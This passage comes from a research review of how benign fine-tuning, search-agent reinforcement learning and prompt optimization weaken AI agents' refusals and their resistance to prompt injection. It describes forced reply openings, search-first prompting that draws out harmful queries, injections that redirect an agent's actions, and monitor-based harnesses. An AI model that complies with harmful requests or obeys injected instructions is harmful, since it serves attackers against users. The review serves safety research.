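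The web prompt also discouraged refusal by including the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand" for every agent, before and after tuning. The comparison between tuned and untuned agents is still fair because the wording did not change, but the models might refuse more often under a neutral prompt.

The study therefore shows that tuning on clean demonstrations can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse, most clearly for Llama, GLM and Gemini on code and for Llama on the web. It does not show that tuning made every agent more willing to do harm. The distinction matters less to someone deploying the agent, since one that completes 57% of harmful requests is more dangerous than one that completes 14%, whatever the reason. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a developer who tuned Llama would want to preserve the refusals it had, whereas one who tuned Qwen for the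 web would need to teach it to refuse, which it rarely did even before tuning.

### How tuning changes the first words of a reply

Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to the start of the agent's reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The chance of a refusal is therefore roughly

P(refusal) ≈ P(the reply opens with "I can't") × P(it goes on to refuse, given that opening).

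Before tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on RedCode-Exec began with "I can't". The replies in the demonstrations open with an action or with reasoning that leads to one. Training makes these openings more probable, and other openings become less probable because the probabilities must sum to one. Hahm and colleagues examined the first three tokens of replies to harmful web tasks and found that tuning had moved probability toward words that begin an action. The shift probably carries over to harmful requests because they have the same format as harmless ones, with the same long prompt and the same kind of page code.

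If tuning had changed only the opening of the replies, restoring it should bring the refusals back. The researchers tested this by forcing every reply from the tuned Llama to begin with "I can't". On WebDojo, harmful completions fell from 76.2% to zero and refusals rose from zero to 100%. The fall in completions is the better evidence, because the WebDojo checker counts a reply that begins with "I can't" as a refusal, which makes the rise in refusals nearly automatic.

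The forced opening sharply reduced clean utility, from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% on household chores. It also worked much less well on harmful code, where completions fell only from 63.4% to 48.1% and refusals rose from 2.6% to 11.1%. In most of those runs the agent began with "I can't" and still did not refuse, so the opening words cannot be the whole explanation for coding agents.

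The tuned Llama starts this experiment with 76.2% harmful completions on WebDojo and 84.3% on household chores, but the main results give 61.9% and 71.8% for what appears to be the same model. The paper does not explain the gaps. They are too small to cast doubt on a fall to zero, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of about ten points elsewhere in the study.

The researchers also examined the tuned agents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it to tell harmful chat instructions from harmless ones. On harmful web requests, the probe's output was positive (harmful) when averaged over the whole request, but negative at the last token before the reply. This suggests that the agents still registered the harmful content, but that this information did not shape how they began to answer.

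A follow-up test makes that interpretation less certain. Adding the probe's direction to the tuned Llama's activations raised refusals of harmful tasks from 6% to 96%, but it also raised refusals of harmless tasks from zero to 98%. At that strength, the direction makes the agent refuse tasks in general and does not help it tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

### A better opening

Hahm and colleagues propose a defense called Prefix Injection Guard (PING), which replaces "I can't" with an opening that still lets the agent help. GPT-4o suggests candidate sentences in rounds, and the researchers test each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. The highest-scoring sentences become examples for GPT-4o in the next round. The winning sentences typically commit the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful or unethical ones. The agent's reply starts with a winning sentence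 and continues from there, with no further training.

On average, PING raised refusals of harmful requests by 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points in each. With PING, the fine-tuned Llama refused 79.4% of WebDojo's harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. When the researchers instead optimized a similar sentence to go at the end of the user's prompt, Llama refused only 14.3% and completed 58.7%, which supports the idea that the first words of the reply matter most.

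The results on code are less consistent. With PING, Llama refused only 35.6% of the harmful tasks and Qwen 29.9%. The researchers could not set the start of the reply for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, so they put the sentence at the end of the prompt, the position that had failed for Llama on the web. Refusals still rose to 73.0% and 69.5%. Larger commercial models may follow a safety instruction wherever it appears.

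PING defends against harmful requests and would not obviously help against prompt injection. An opening that reminds the agent to refuse harmful requests does not specify whose instructions to follow, and might lead the agent to abandon the user's task.

### What research on chat models adds

Researchers had already found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in ordinary chat models. Hahm and colleagues report a single before-and-after comparison for each model, and the earlier work helps readers judge how far to trust that comparison.

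Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same training with different random seeds. They tuned a small Llama and a small Mistral model on two sets of everyday questions and answers, five times each, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. Tuning increased compliance in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the tuned Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

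This nine-point spread is only a rough guide because the two studies use different models and benchmarks, but it suggests that chance could explain the small changes in refusals for Qwen and GLM on the web and for GPT-4o-mini on code. Llama's drop of 24 points on the web and Gemini's drop of 17 on code are harder to attribute to chance. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and found that it complied with fewer unsafe requests afterwards, probably because OpenAI adds safety measures to its fine-tuning service. This would fit the almost unchanged refusal rate that Hahm and colleagues found for the same model.

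He, Xia and Henderson concluded in 2024 that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to damage safety the most, according to the summary by Fraser and colleagues. CodeActInstruct includes 1,732 mathematics problems, but nobody appears to have tested whether they contribute to the loss of refusals in coding agents.

Who wrote the answers may matter as much as their format. Training did far less harm when Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in their datasets with ones the small Llama had written itself. They conclude that the damage comes more from unfamiliar content or style than from fine-tuning itself. The coding demonstrations in CodeActInstruct came from other models, so they would have been unfamiliar to every agent in the study by Hahm and colleagues. Reinforcement learning might do less harm, because the agent learns from its own attempts.

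Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, paired a set of everyday questions with answers written by people, by one Llama model, or by four models from different developers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version, then had a language model rate the replies to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Some requests were plain, and others included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

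On plain requests, the smaller model gave seriously harmful replies (rated 4 or 5) 1% of the time before tuning, 4% after training on its own synthetic answers, and 47% after training on human ones. With jailbreaks, the rate was 38% before tuning, 66% after training on its own answers, and 54% after training on human ones. Training on synthetic answers thus mostly preserved refusals of plain requests, but not of jailbreaks. The models tuned on synthetic answers also wrote much better replies than those tuned on human answers, which makes their harmful replies more usable. WebDojo and RedCode-Exec contain no such jailbreaks, so an agent that keeps its refusals on these benchmarks may still have become less resistant to jailbreaks.

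Mixing several source models did not reliably help. The table shows how often the larger Llama gave seriously harmful replies to requests with jailbreaks, by the size of the models that wrote its training answers. The rate was 14% before tuning.

| Size of source models | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Small (7 to 10 billion parameters) | 64% | 40% |
| Medium (70 to 123 billion) | 22% | 29% |
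| Large (405 billion or more, or undisclosed) | 30% | 51% |

Diversity reduced the damage when the source models were small and increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt conjecture that each large model's answers encode its own safety policy and that a mixture sends conflicting signals. The sources also differ in style and training, so the experiment cannot isolate diversity as the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Using more models to generate agent data makes the data more varied, but it does not necessarily make the agent safer.

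### When harmless data teaches a model to stop refusing

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the risk from a harmless example depends on how the model would have responded to it before training. If the model would have refused a harmless request and the training data contains a helpful answer, training pushes it from refusal to compliance, just as harmful training data does. This can also make the model more likely to comply with requests it should refuse.

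They tested this by inserting alarming keywords into harmless instructions and keeping the original harmless answers. Four keywords in a block at the end made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 94% of the instructions before training, yet after training it complied with only 5% of a separate set of harmful requests. With the same four keywords scattered through the instruction, it refused 91% before training and complied with 69% of the harmful requests afterwards.

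Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. When the keywords always appear at the end, the model can learn to ignore that part of the instruction and otherwise refuse as before, which it cannot do when they are scattered. Training with a single scattered keyword, which triggered refusals only 33% of the time, led to 11% compliance. The data therefore has to include many requests that the model would otherwise refuse, as well as prevent the shortcut. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap between 5% and 69% is much larger than the variation between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured.

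In a second experiment the researchers dropped the keywords and had a program rewrite 100 harmless instructions at four levels, each more likely than the last to make the model refuse, while keeping the answers the same. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions. After training on each level, a judge rated the harmfulness of the model's replies to harmful requests at 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on the original instructions gave 1.00, about the same as the untrained model. A filter that checks data for harmful content would not catch the dangerous versions. Llama Guard, a model built for this, flagged none of the examples in the researchers' main dataset of rewritten instructions.

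It is unclear whether this account explains why agents lose refusals. It would fit if chat models often decline harmless agent tasks, for instance by replying that they cannot browse the web. The demonstrations would then train away many refusals, with no obvious shortcut. But a model has little reason to refuse a mathematics problem or a household chore in a text simulator, and coding agents trained on such tasks also lost refusals. If the models rarely refused these tasks before tuning, this account predicts that they would lose few refusals, and the shift toward replies that open with an action would better explain the loss.

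Hahm and colleagues did not report how often the untuned models refused the training tasks. Counting those refusals would only require running each untuned model on the training set. A developer could then leave out the tasks that model refused, retrain, and see whether the agent kept more of its refusals.

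## Search agents trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary questions

Reinforcement learning might preserve refusals better than supervised fine-tuning did in the web and coding agents. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, using models trained to answer questions with a search engine. The trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before. But when the researchers made them search before writing anything else, the models often sent one unsafe query after another.

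### A reward for finding the answer

The researchers started from Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion, all of which already follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each model reasons briefly, sends a query, reads the top three results, then searches again or answers. For example, when asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates, the trained Qwen looks up the politician, finds that the party is Mexican, and then searches for the winner in Mexico.

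The training questions came from two existing collections, HotpotQA (91,000 questions that require combining several facts) and Natural Questions (307,000 questions that people typed into Google). Each question has a short factual answer that a program can match against the agent's. A correct answer earns 1.0 if the reply follows the required sequence of reasoning, search and answer, and 0.8 if it does not. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.3 if the search results contained the correct one, and 0.2 otherwise. A reply with no answer and the wrong format earns nothing.

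This reward favors replies that include a search, and it gives a little credit for a query that finds the right passage even if the model then misreads it. A refusal could score at most 0.3, and no question in the collections should be refused. The reward does not depend on whether a query would help someone do harm, because no query on these questions would.

### Three scores for each harmful request

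Yang and colleagues ran their main evaluation on 871 one-sentence harmful requests from four public benchmarks, on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. Prometheus-2, a language model built for grading text, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for refusal and for answer safety. It also gave every query a search safety score, based on how far the results would help someone carry out the harmful activity. The researchers converted all three scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. On 100 requests, the model's scores correlated well with those of two human raters (0.82 to 0.88), though the humans were somewhat harsher.

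In normal use, refusal scores rose slightly after training, from 91.8 to 92.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. These results agree with the finding in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards leaves refusals intact. The trained Qwen often declines a harmful request in its reasoning, writes "Instead", and then searches for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering.

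The search safety scores in normal use, without any special prompting, are less reassuring. The small Qwen scored 72.3, but Llama scored 41.3 and, with Google as its search engine, sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety. A developer who checked only refusals would have passed this model, although most of its queries were unsafe. The untrained Llama usually refuses harmful requests and rarely searches, so training seems to have made it search even when it refuses.

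### When the search comes first

In the search-first test, an added instruction from the user or a fixed opening makes the model send a query at the start of its reply. All three scores then fall. The trained Qwen's search safety score drops from 72.3 in normal use to 22.7 with the most damaging opening. This is the 68.6% drop reported in Yang and colleagues' abstract, although the abstract describes it as relative to the original Qwen. The original models also become less safe when they have to search first, as the table shows. The trained models' search-first scores are averages over four openings, with Wikipedia as the search corpus.

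| Model | Situation | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original | Normal use | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| Qwen 7B, trained | Normal use | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, original | Search first | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained | Search first | 74.9 | 70.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3B, original | Normal use | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Llama 3B, trained | Normal use | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
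| Llama 3B, original | Search first | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, trained | Search first | 80.4 | 78.3 | 16.7 |

The effect is much smaller when trained models are compared with their originals under the same condition. Search safety differs by about 7 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama, and refusal hardly differs. The comparison is rough because the originals' scores come from a separate experiment and may cover a different mix of openings. The original Llama scored 27.6 in another measurement, which would make its gap 11 points.

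There is better evidence that training does some damage. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* tested Qwen and Llama at intervals over 200 training steps and found that accuracy on ordinary questions rose, while safety fell when the models had to search first. According to its ICML 2026 abstract, the decline appeared in as few as 50 steps. The trained Qwen also scored lower on safety than the original at each of the first five queries in a reply. In one printed example, the original and trained models had to search first after a request about money laundering. The original sent one safe query and stopped, while the trained model sent three harmful ones, each about a different stage of the crime. Llama usually sent only one query, so the finding about successive queries applies mainly to Qwen.

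### Why the order matters

Yang and colleagues explain the result as a conflict between two kinds of training. The original safety training taught the model to refuse and change the subject, while the later reward taught it to send queries that closely match the request. If the model refuses first, its explanation of why the request is wrong becomes part of the context for the query, and the query tends to be harmless. If it searches first, it has only the harmful request to work from. On a measure where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between the trained Qwen's first query and the request rose from 0.62 in normal use to 0.86 when the search came first.

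This resembles the finding that the first words of a reply largely decide whether a web agent refuses. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary safety training, which it says often changes little beyond the opening words of a refusal. But losing those words only partly explains the result here. When the researchers made the trained Qwen begin its reply by agreeing to help, without starting a search, it still scored 60 to 64 for search safety. It scored 23 to 29 when the opening started a search. The corresponding scores for Llama were about 25 and 13.

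One variant put a short refusal before the forced search, which directly tests whether order matters. Qwen's search safety recovered to 46.0, but Llama's stayed at 12.8, no better than without the refusal. Llama's did improve somewhat when the search engine was Google, so order clearly matters for Qwen and less consistently for Llama. In both models, the short refusal protected much less than the full change of subject that Qwen makes in normal use. Refusal scores stayed above 92 in this variant while answer safety fell to 70.9 for Qwen and 81.5 for Llama, so a reply can open with a refusal and still go on to help.

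The models' activations also suggest that refusing and choosing a query are partly separate. The researchers found a direction in the original Qwen's activations that distinguishes harmful queries from harmless ones and is almost perpendicular to the direction associated with refusal. Shifting the activations toward the harmless end raised the number of safe queries from 78 to 158 out of 267. During training, the activations moved toward the harmful end.

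The larger models fit the pattern but are weaker evidence about its cause, because their results again compare trained models with themselves. Search safety fell from 22.8 to 8.8 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen when it had to search first, and from 51.0 to 31.5 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues report that trained models scored below their originals at every size, and that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) did more damage than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. They suspect that GRPO reinforces harmful-looking query habits more strongly because it gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit.

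### Other search agents in normal use

Two other groups trained search agents on ordinary questions and tested them without forcing them to search. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used about 79,000 questions. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included a model trained in a similar way for comparison. The table shows the percentage of replies that a language model judged harmful, before and after training. RRB (the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark) and StrongREJECT contain mostly plain harmful requests, while WildTeaming adds jailbreaks.

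| Study and model | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 3B, PPO | 39.8 → 51.4 | 52.7 → 63.5 | 87.5 → 88.6 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 7B, PPO | 29.1 → 32.4 | 27.3 → 36.3 | 83.9 → 87.3 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 7B, GRPO | 29.1 → 23.0 | 27.3 → 20.0 | 83.9 → 78.8 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 37.3 → 44.4 | 32.3 → 41.9 | 86.8 → 87.0 |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 8B | 16.4 → 49.1 | 10.2 → 22.5 | 55.2 → 60.2 |

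Harmful replies increased in four of the five rows, so the problem does not always require an unusual prompt. The exception is GRPO, the method that did more damage in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. One possible reason is a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhan and colleagues, who found GRPO unstable, gave this penalty a weight of 0.05 and added a second stabilizing term. The main runs by Yang and colleagues used a weight of 0.001. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the penalty alone.

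Much of the harmful behavior was present before training. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen gave harmful replies to 14.3% of StrongREJECT requests with no search tool, 27.3% when it could choose to search, and 51.0% when the software always searched for the user's exact words first. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also starts from the observation that agents comply with requests the same model refuses in chat, and it looks for the cause in the agent's context. Training search agents on ordinary questions seems to widen the safety gap that the search tool itself creates.

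### What query scores miss

Scoring each query reveals failures that refusal scores miss. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that agents in general should be judged directly on their actions, because refusal is all-or-nothing, whereas a safe agent often needs to do the task within limits. Unsafe searches and harmful replies had a correlation of 0.75 across the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested.

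Even so, a safe query score does not guarantee a safe reply. Shen and colleagues note that an agent can split a harmful goal into several queries that each look innocent, and they found harmful replies even when every query was rated safe. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, blocking unsafe queries only reduced harmful replies from the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%. An agent that writes an unsafe query has often already accepted the request, and it may then answer from what it learned in earlier training.

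The experiments by Yang and colleagues do not establish how much of the harmful content in the models' answers came from search results. Answers were about as safe when the models searched Google as when they searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, although Google should return more harmful content. This suggests that the models produced much of it themselves.

### How realistic the test is

Any user can add an instruction to search first, which lowered Qwen's search safety to 28.8 or 38.8, depending on the wording. Setting the opening of the reply in advance, by contrast, requires a downloadable model or a programming interface that allows it. A product that always searches before answering would create a similar situation without any manipulation. However, commercial services may screen requests and replies, and the study tested models without such protection. It also used one-sentence requests,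 so it provides little evidence about longer tasks in which an agent acts on what it finds.

All the trained models were small or medium-sized by current standards. The search tool's effect may shrink in more capable models, since a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, before any training on questions, gave harmful replies to 7.9% of StrongREJECT requests as a search agent and 8.8% without search. However, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful AgentHarm tasks when used as plain tool-calling agents.

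None of these studies used synthetic questions for ordinary training. Newer search agents are trained on them, including the agent in *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but nobody appears to have run the search-first test on such an agent. The reward would create the same problem if every synthetic question had a harmless answer to find.

### Putting safety into the search reward

Yang and colleagues repaired the damage by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

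r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d),

where h is the original model's activation at the start of the query, d is the direction associated with harmful queries, and λ is a weight, set at 16. The penalty applies only when the activation points toward the harmful end. After 200 steps on ordinary questions, the trained Qwen scored 39.7 for search-first safety, against 37.0 for the original, and Llama scored 24.8 against 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions held up. The repair therefore removes the damage from training but leaves the original weakness, since scores of 40 and 25 are still poor. It also needs harmful examples at one remove, because the researchers used 600 harmful requests to find the direction.

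Zhan and colleagues added about 12,000 harmful requests to the training data, many of them jailbreaks. They rewarded replies that were both safe and helpful, with a small bonus for each safe search query and a larger deduction for each unsafe one. With PPO, the share of harmful replies from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen fell to 2.2% on RRB, 0.2% on StrongREJECT and 1.9% on WildTeaming, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Without the bonus and deduction for queries, the rates were 8.9%, 5.8% and 3.6%. Shen and colleagues tested the method with a different judge and found that about 20% of replies were harmful on average. The original tests seem to have used the same judge that supplied the training reward, which may have made the method look safer than it was.

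Shen and colleagues train the model on individual steps. Their method finds the first risky action in a failed run, asks the model for a safer alternative, and trains it to prefer that alternative in the same situation. With 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions, the average rate of harmful replies fell to 18.0% for Qwen and 14.6% for Llama. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* instead makes refusal an action the agent can choose, like any other tool call. Adding this option and a safety check to GPT-4o and GPT-5, without training, made them more cautious, but they refused 19% and 24% of harmless AgentHarm tasks, respectively.

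Safety training may last longer when it takes place in the agent's own setting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four models to prefer safer runs on simulated tool-use tasks, then to prefer more helpful ones. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived the second stage. Before this training, the models were unsafe on these tasks, even though their developers had already trained them for safety. The result does not contradict the search studies, because most of the tasks were legitimate requests with hidden risks, such as deleting files to free disk space, and the training compared pairs of finished runs.

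## Prompts optimized on generated read-only questions

Unlike fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, prompt optimization doesn't change the model's weights. Any caution the model learned in safety training remains, but a new prompt can change how often the agent acts on it. Imran Ahamed, co-founder of a cybersecurity company, tested how optimizing a prompt on tasks without attacks affects resistance to prompt injection. The first results suggested that resistance falls, but the test was too small to establish this.

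### How a program searches for a prompt

Besides instructions, a prompt often contains a few worked examples, which are records of similar tasks done well. The search program, or optimizer, keeps the instructions s and examples E with the highest average score on n training tasks:

(s*, E*) = argmax_{s, E} (1/n) Σ_i score(s, E, x_i),

where x_i is the i-th task. Worked examples influence an agent in much the same way as demonstrations do in fine-tuning, since a language model tends to continue a pattern in its context. Examples from clean tasks show an agent that reads a message and uses what it finds, never one that ignores a planted instruction.

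DSPy, an open-source framework for building software from language model calls, offers several optimizers. BootstrapFewShot runs the agent on the training tasks and copies some of the successful runs into the prompt as worked examples. MIPROv2 gathers several sets of examples this way and has a language model write alternative instructions. It then tests combinations of example sets and instructions, using earlier scores to decide which to try next. GEPA has a language model read records of the agent's runs, diagnose the mistakes and rewrite the instructions. It keeps the prompts that do best on different validation tasks and develops new ones from them.

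### Clean questions, then attacks

*Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (Ahamed, 2026) used the simulated office from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. AgentDojo has too few tasks for an optimizer to learn from, so Ahamed had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet generate 200 more from the benchmark's own data. A program checked that each answer appeared in the data and removed near-copies of the test tasks, which left 192. None of these contained an attack. All were read-only questions, because AgentDojo uses handwritten code to check actions such as sending an email, and Ahamed could not generate that code automatically.

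GPT-4o-mini was the agent and also judged the answers during optimization. Ahamed then tested each prompt on five office tasks with one attacker goal and two static attacks, one weak and one harder, and scored the runs with AgentDojo's code. The table gives Ahamed's first results. Security is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker failed.

| Prompt | Weak attack: tasks completed | Weak attack: security | Harder attack: tasks completed | Harder attack: security |
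|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| BootstrapFewShot | 60% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| MIPROv2 | 40% | 80% | 20% | 60% |

The agent completed more tasks with either optimized prompt, but security against the harder attack fell from 80% to 60%. Ahamed hypothesizes that optimization fits the prompt closely to the training questions, which leaves the agent more exposed when a strong attack creates an unfamiliar situation. Each percentage comes from only five runs, so the drop amounts to one more successful attack.

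Ahamed later added GEPA and repeated the test with two more random seeds. Over three seeds, average security against the harder attack was 0.600 for BootstrapFewShot and 0.733 for both MIPROv2 and GEPA, compared with 0.80 for the original prompt. BootstrapFewShot had scored highest of the three optimizers on the first seed but scored lowest on average, and Ahamed withdrew the first ranking in a notice at the top of the post. All three optimized prompts still scored below the original, a trend Ahamed calls suggestive.

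### How much 15 runs can establish

With five tasks and three seeds, each average covers 15 runs. The original prompt's 0.80 corresponds to 12 safe runs, 0.733 to 11, and BootstrapFewShot's 0.600 to 9. If the runs were independent, two equally secure prompts would differ by at least as much as 12 and 9 about 43% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at roughly 55% to 93% for the original prompt and 36% to 80% for BootstrapFewShot. MIPROv2 and GEPA each differ from the original by a single run.

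The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the seeds reuse the same five tasks and the same attacker goal, so a task that happens to be easy to attack counts three times. Detecting a real drop from 80% to 60% four times out of five would take about 80 independent runs per prompt. Ahamed planned something close to this, with about 20 tasks from each of AgentDojo's four settings, three seeds and four attacks.

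No results from the larger test appear to have been published, although Ahamed's original target was four to six weeks and the correction dates from June 2026. The package is still available, but its listing on PyPI, the public index of Python software, now describes a broader project for "secure, authorized, and reviewable AI agents".

### An agent too inactive to attack

With the original prompt, the agent completed no tasks under any seed. Ahamed reports that it called the wrong tool, passed the wrong arguments or failed to find the answer in the tool's output. An agent cannot obey a planted instruction if it never opens the email containing it, so the original prompt's high security may reflect inactivity, much like the "security through incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues saw in web agents. If so, optimization could lower security just by getting the agent to read the emails. The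 agent was not completely inactive, though, since the harder attack succeeded in one of the first five runs.

A larger test could separate these explanations by counting how often the agent reads the planted text and how often it then starts on the attacker's task. It would also help to start from a handwritten prompt with which the agent already completes most tasks, and to include runs without attacks. All 30 of the first runs contained an attack, so they did not measure clean utility. The gain in completed tasks also needs checking. The training questions drew on the same emails and calendar entries as the test tasks, so some worked examples may have contained useful facts about the test mailbox.

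Ahamed's result is therefore a hypothesis, but the test design is usable. It keeps the model fixed, optimizes only the prompt on generated tasks without attacks, and then measures resistance to attack. Each full run costs $15 to $20.

### Searching on clean tasks alone

Newer optimizers go beyond the prompt and rewrite the agent's harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt and tools and controls how it runs. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which tasks to run next during this optimization. The method groups the agent's failures into recurring patterns and has a language model estimate how much progress another attempt at each pattern would bring. At each step, it either revisits a known weakness or tries new tasks to find other weaknesses.

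With GPT-5.5 as the agent, this raised the success rate on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, from 55.4% for the same optimizer with a fixed task order to 59.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the rate rose from 72.5% to 80.0%.

Park and colleagues say they did not evaluate security or misuse. They warn that the search can change how the agent builds commands and what its tools allow, so better task scores do not make a harness safe to deploy. They recommend separate security tests, and human review of any change to the agent's permissions.

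Like the task generator SENTINEL, ActiveSaddler misses the problem of agents obeying attackers, because the failures it works from never include it. The language model's rating of a weakness covers the risk of side effects, but only in the sense of breaking other tasks. A change that gave the agent broader file access could therefore pass every check if it helped the agent complete more tasks.

### Scoring safety and task success together

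Adding attacks to the search creates a different problem, because the easiest way to stop every attack is to stop the agent from doing anything. Two recent optimizers deal with this through their scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, pair every search task with an attack and count only the runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. They call this share Safe Success:

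SS = (1/N) Σ_i (1 − a_i) · u_i,

where a_i is 1 if the attack succeeds in run i and u_i is 1 if the agent completes the user's task. An agent that refuses everything scores zero.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, include clean tasks, harmful requests and prompt injections in the search, and rank each harness by clean utility minus attack success rate. Refusing everything again scores zero, but scores can also be negative. Without a defense, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 58.6% of AgentDojo tasks and attacks succeeded 62.1% of the time, which gives −3.5, so refusing everything would count as a small improvement. A short preliminary test is also meant to catch severe over-refusal.

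In Ahamed's first results, utility minus attack success under the harder attack is 0 − 20 = −20 for the original prompt and 20 − 40 = −20 for both optimized prompts. The three prompts therefore tie on this score, although the optimized ones appear less secure on attack success alone. Safe Success would be zero for the original prompt under both attacks. For BootstrapFewShot, it would be 60% under the weak attack and at most 20% under the harder one.

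### What the two optimizers achieved

HARDE adds a monitor, a language model that checks the agent's proposed actions, and optimizes three parts of the harness around it. The trigger allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the monitor. The monitor part sets how the monitor judges the actions it receives, and the feedback part gives the agent instructions for continuing after a block. Claude Opus 4.7 first tries a change to each part separately and writes a guide from the results, then revises one part per round for up to ten rounds.

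The table shows Safe Success on held-out cases, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both agent and monitor. Meta-Harness is a general optimizer that Liu and colleagues ran on the same attacked cases.

| Benchmark | No defense | Meta-Harness | HARDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 16.1% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDyn | 81.6% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| Agent-SafetyBench (subset) | 62.7% | 69.4% | 76.4% |

SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, and the search used three of them, so the large gain on it is based on little data. Its attacks also arrive through the agent's system prompt, whereas AgentDyn's arrive in tool outputs, as in ordinary prompt injection.

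A test with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller monitor, shows most clearly why a combined score is needed. Before optimization, the monitor stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks, down from 92.5% with no defense. Optimizing the harness around the same monitor raised task completion to 94.7% and still stopped every attack. When Liu and colleagues removed the attacks from AgentDyn, the agent completed 94% of tasks with an optimized harness and 90% with no defense.

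EvoSafeHarness searches for a separate harness for each model and type of work. A language model writes a plain-language policy and code that can block tool calls, tests them, studies the failures and tries again. The next table shows results on held-out tasks, averaged over five models and across file management, finance and telecom support. Li and colleagues used two expert-designed defenses, CaMeL and Progent, unchanged throughout.

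| Defense | Clean tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness but prevented far more useful work. EvoSafeHarness had the advantage of fifteen tailored searches. In one finance case, an injection led the agent to try to sell shares when the user had asked it to buy them. The harness did not detect the injected text, but it blocked the sale because it contradicted the user's request.

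The search also removed unhelpful protections. In one telecom harness, it dropped a general safety policy because the policy lowered utility by 10 points and stopped no attacks that more specific checks missed.

Neither paper appears to have run its optimizer without attacks in the search set. Their results show that a search with attacks can find good defenses, but they do not measure how much resistance a search without attacks loses. Adding injections to half of the generated questions in Ahamed's setup could allow that comparison, provided the score also penalized the attacker's success. *SAPO* (Boateng, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect security scores and better task accuracy from a prompt optimizer that favors candidates above a minimum security score, but it tested the optimizer on language tasks and harmful requests, not on agents with tools.

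### Rules that fit only the search attacks

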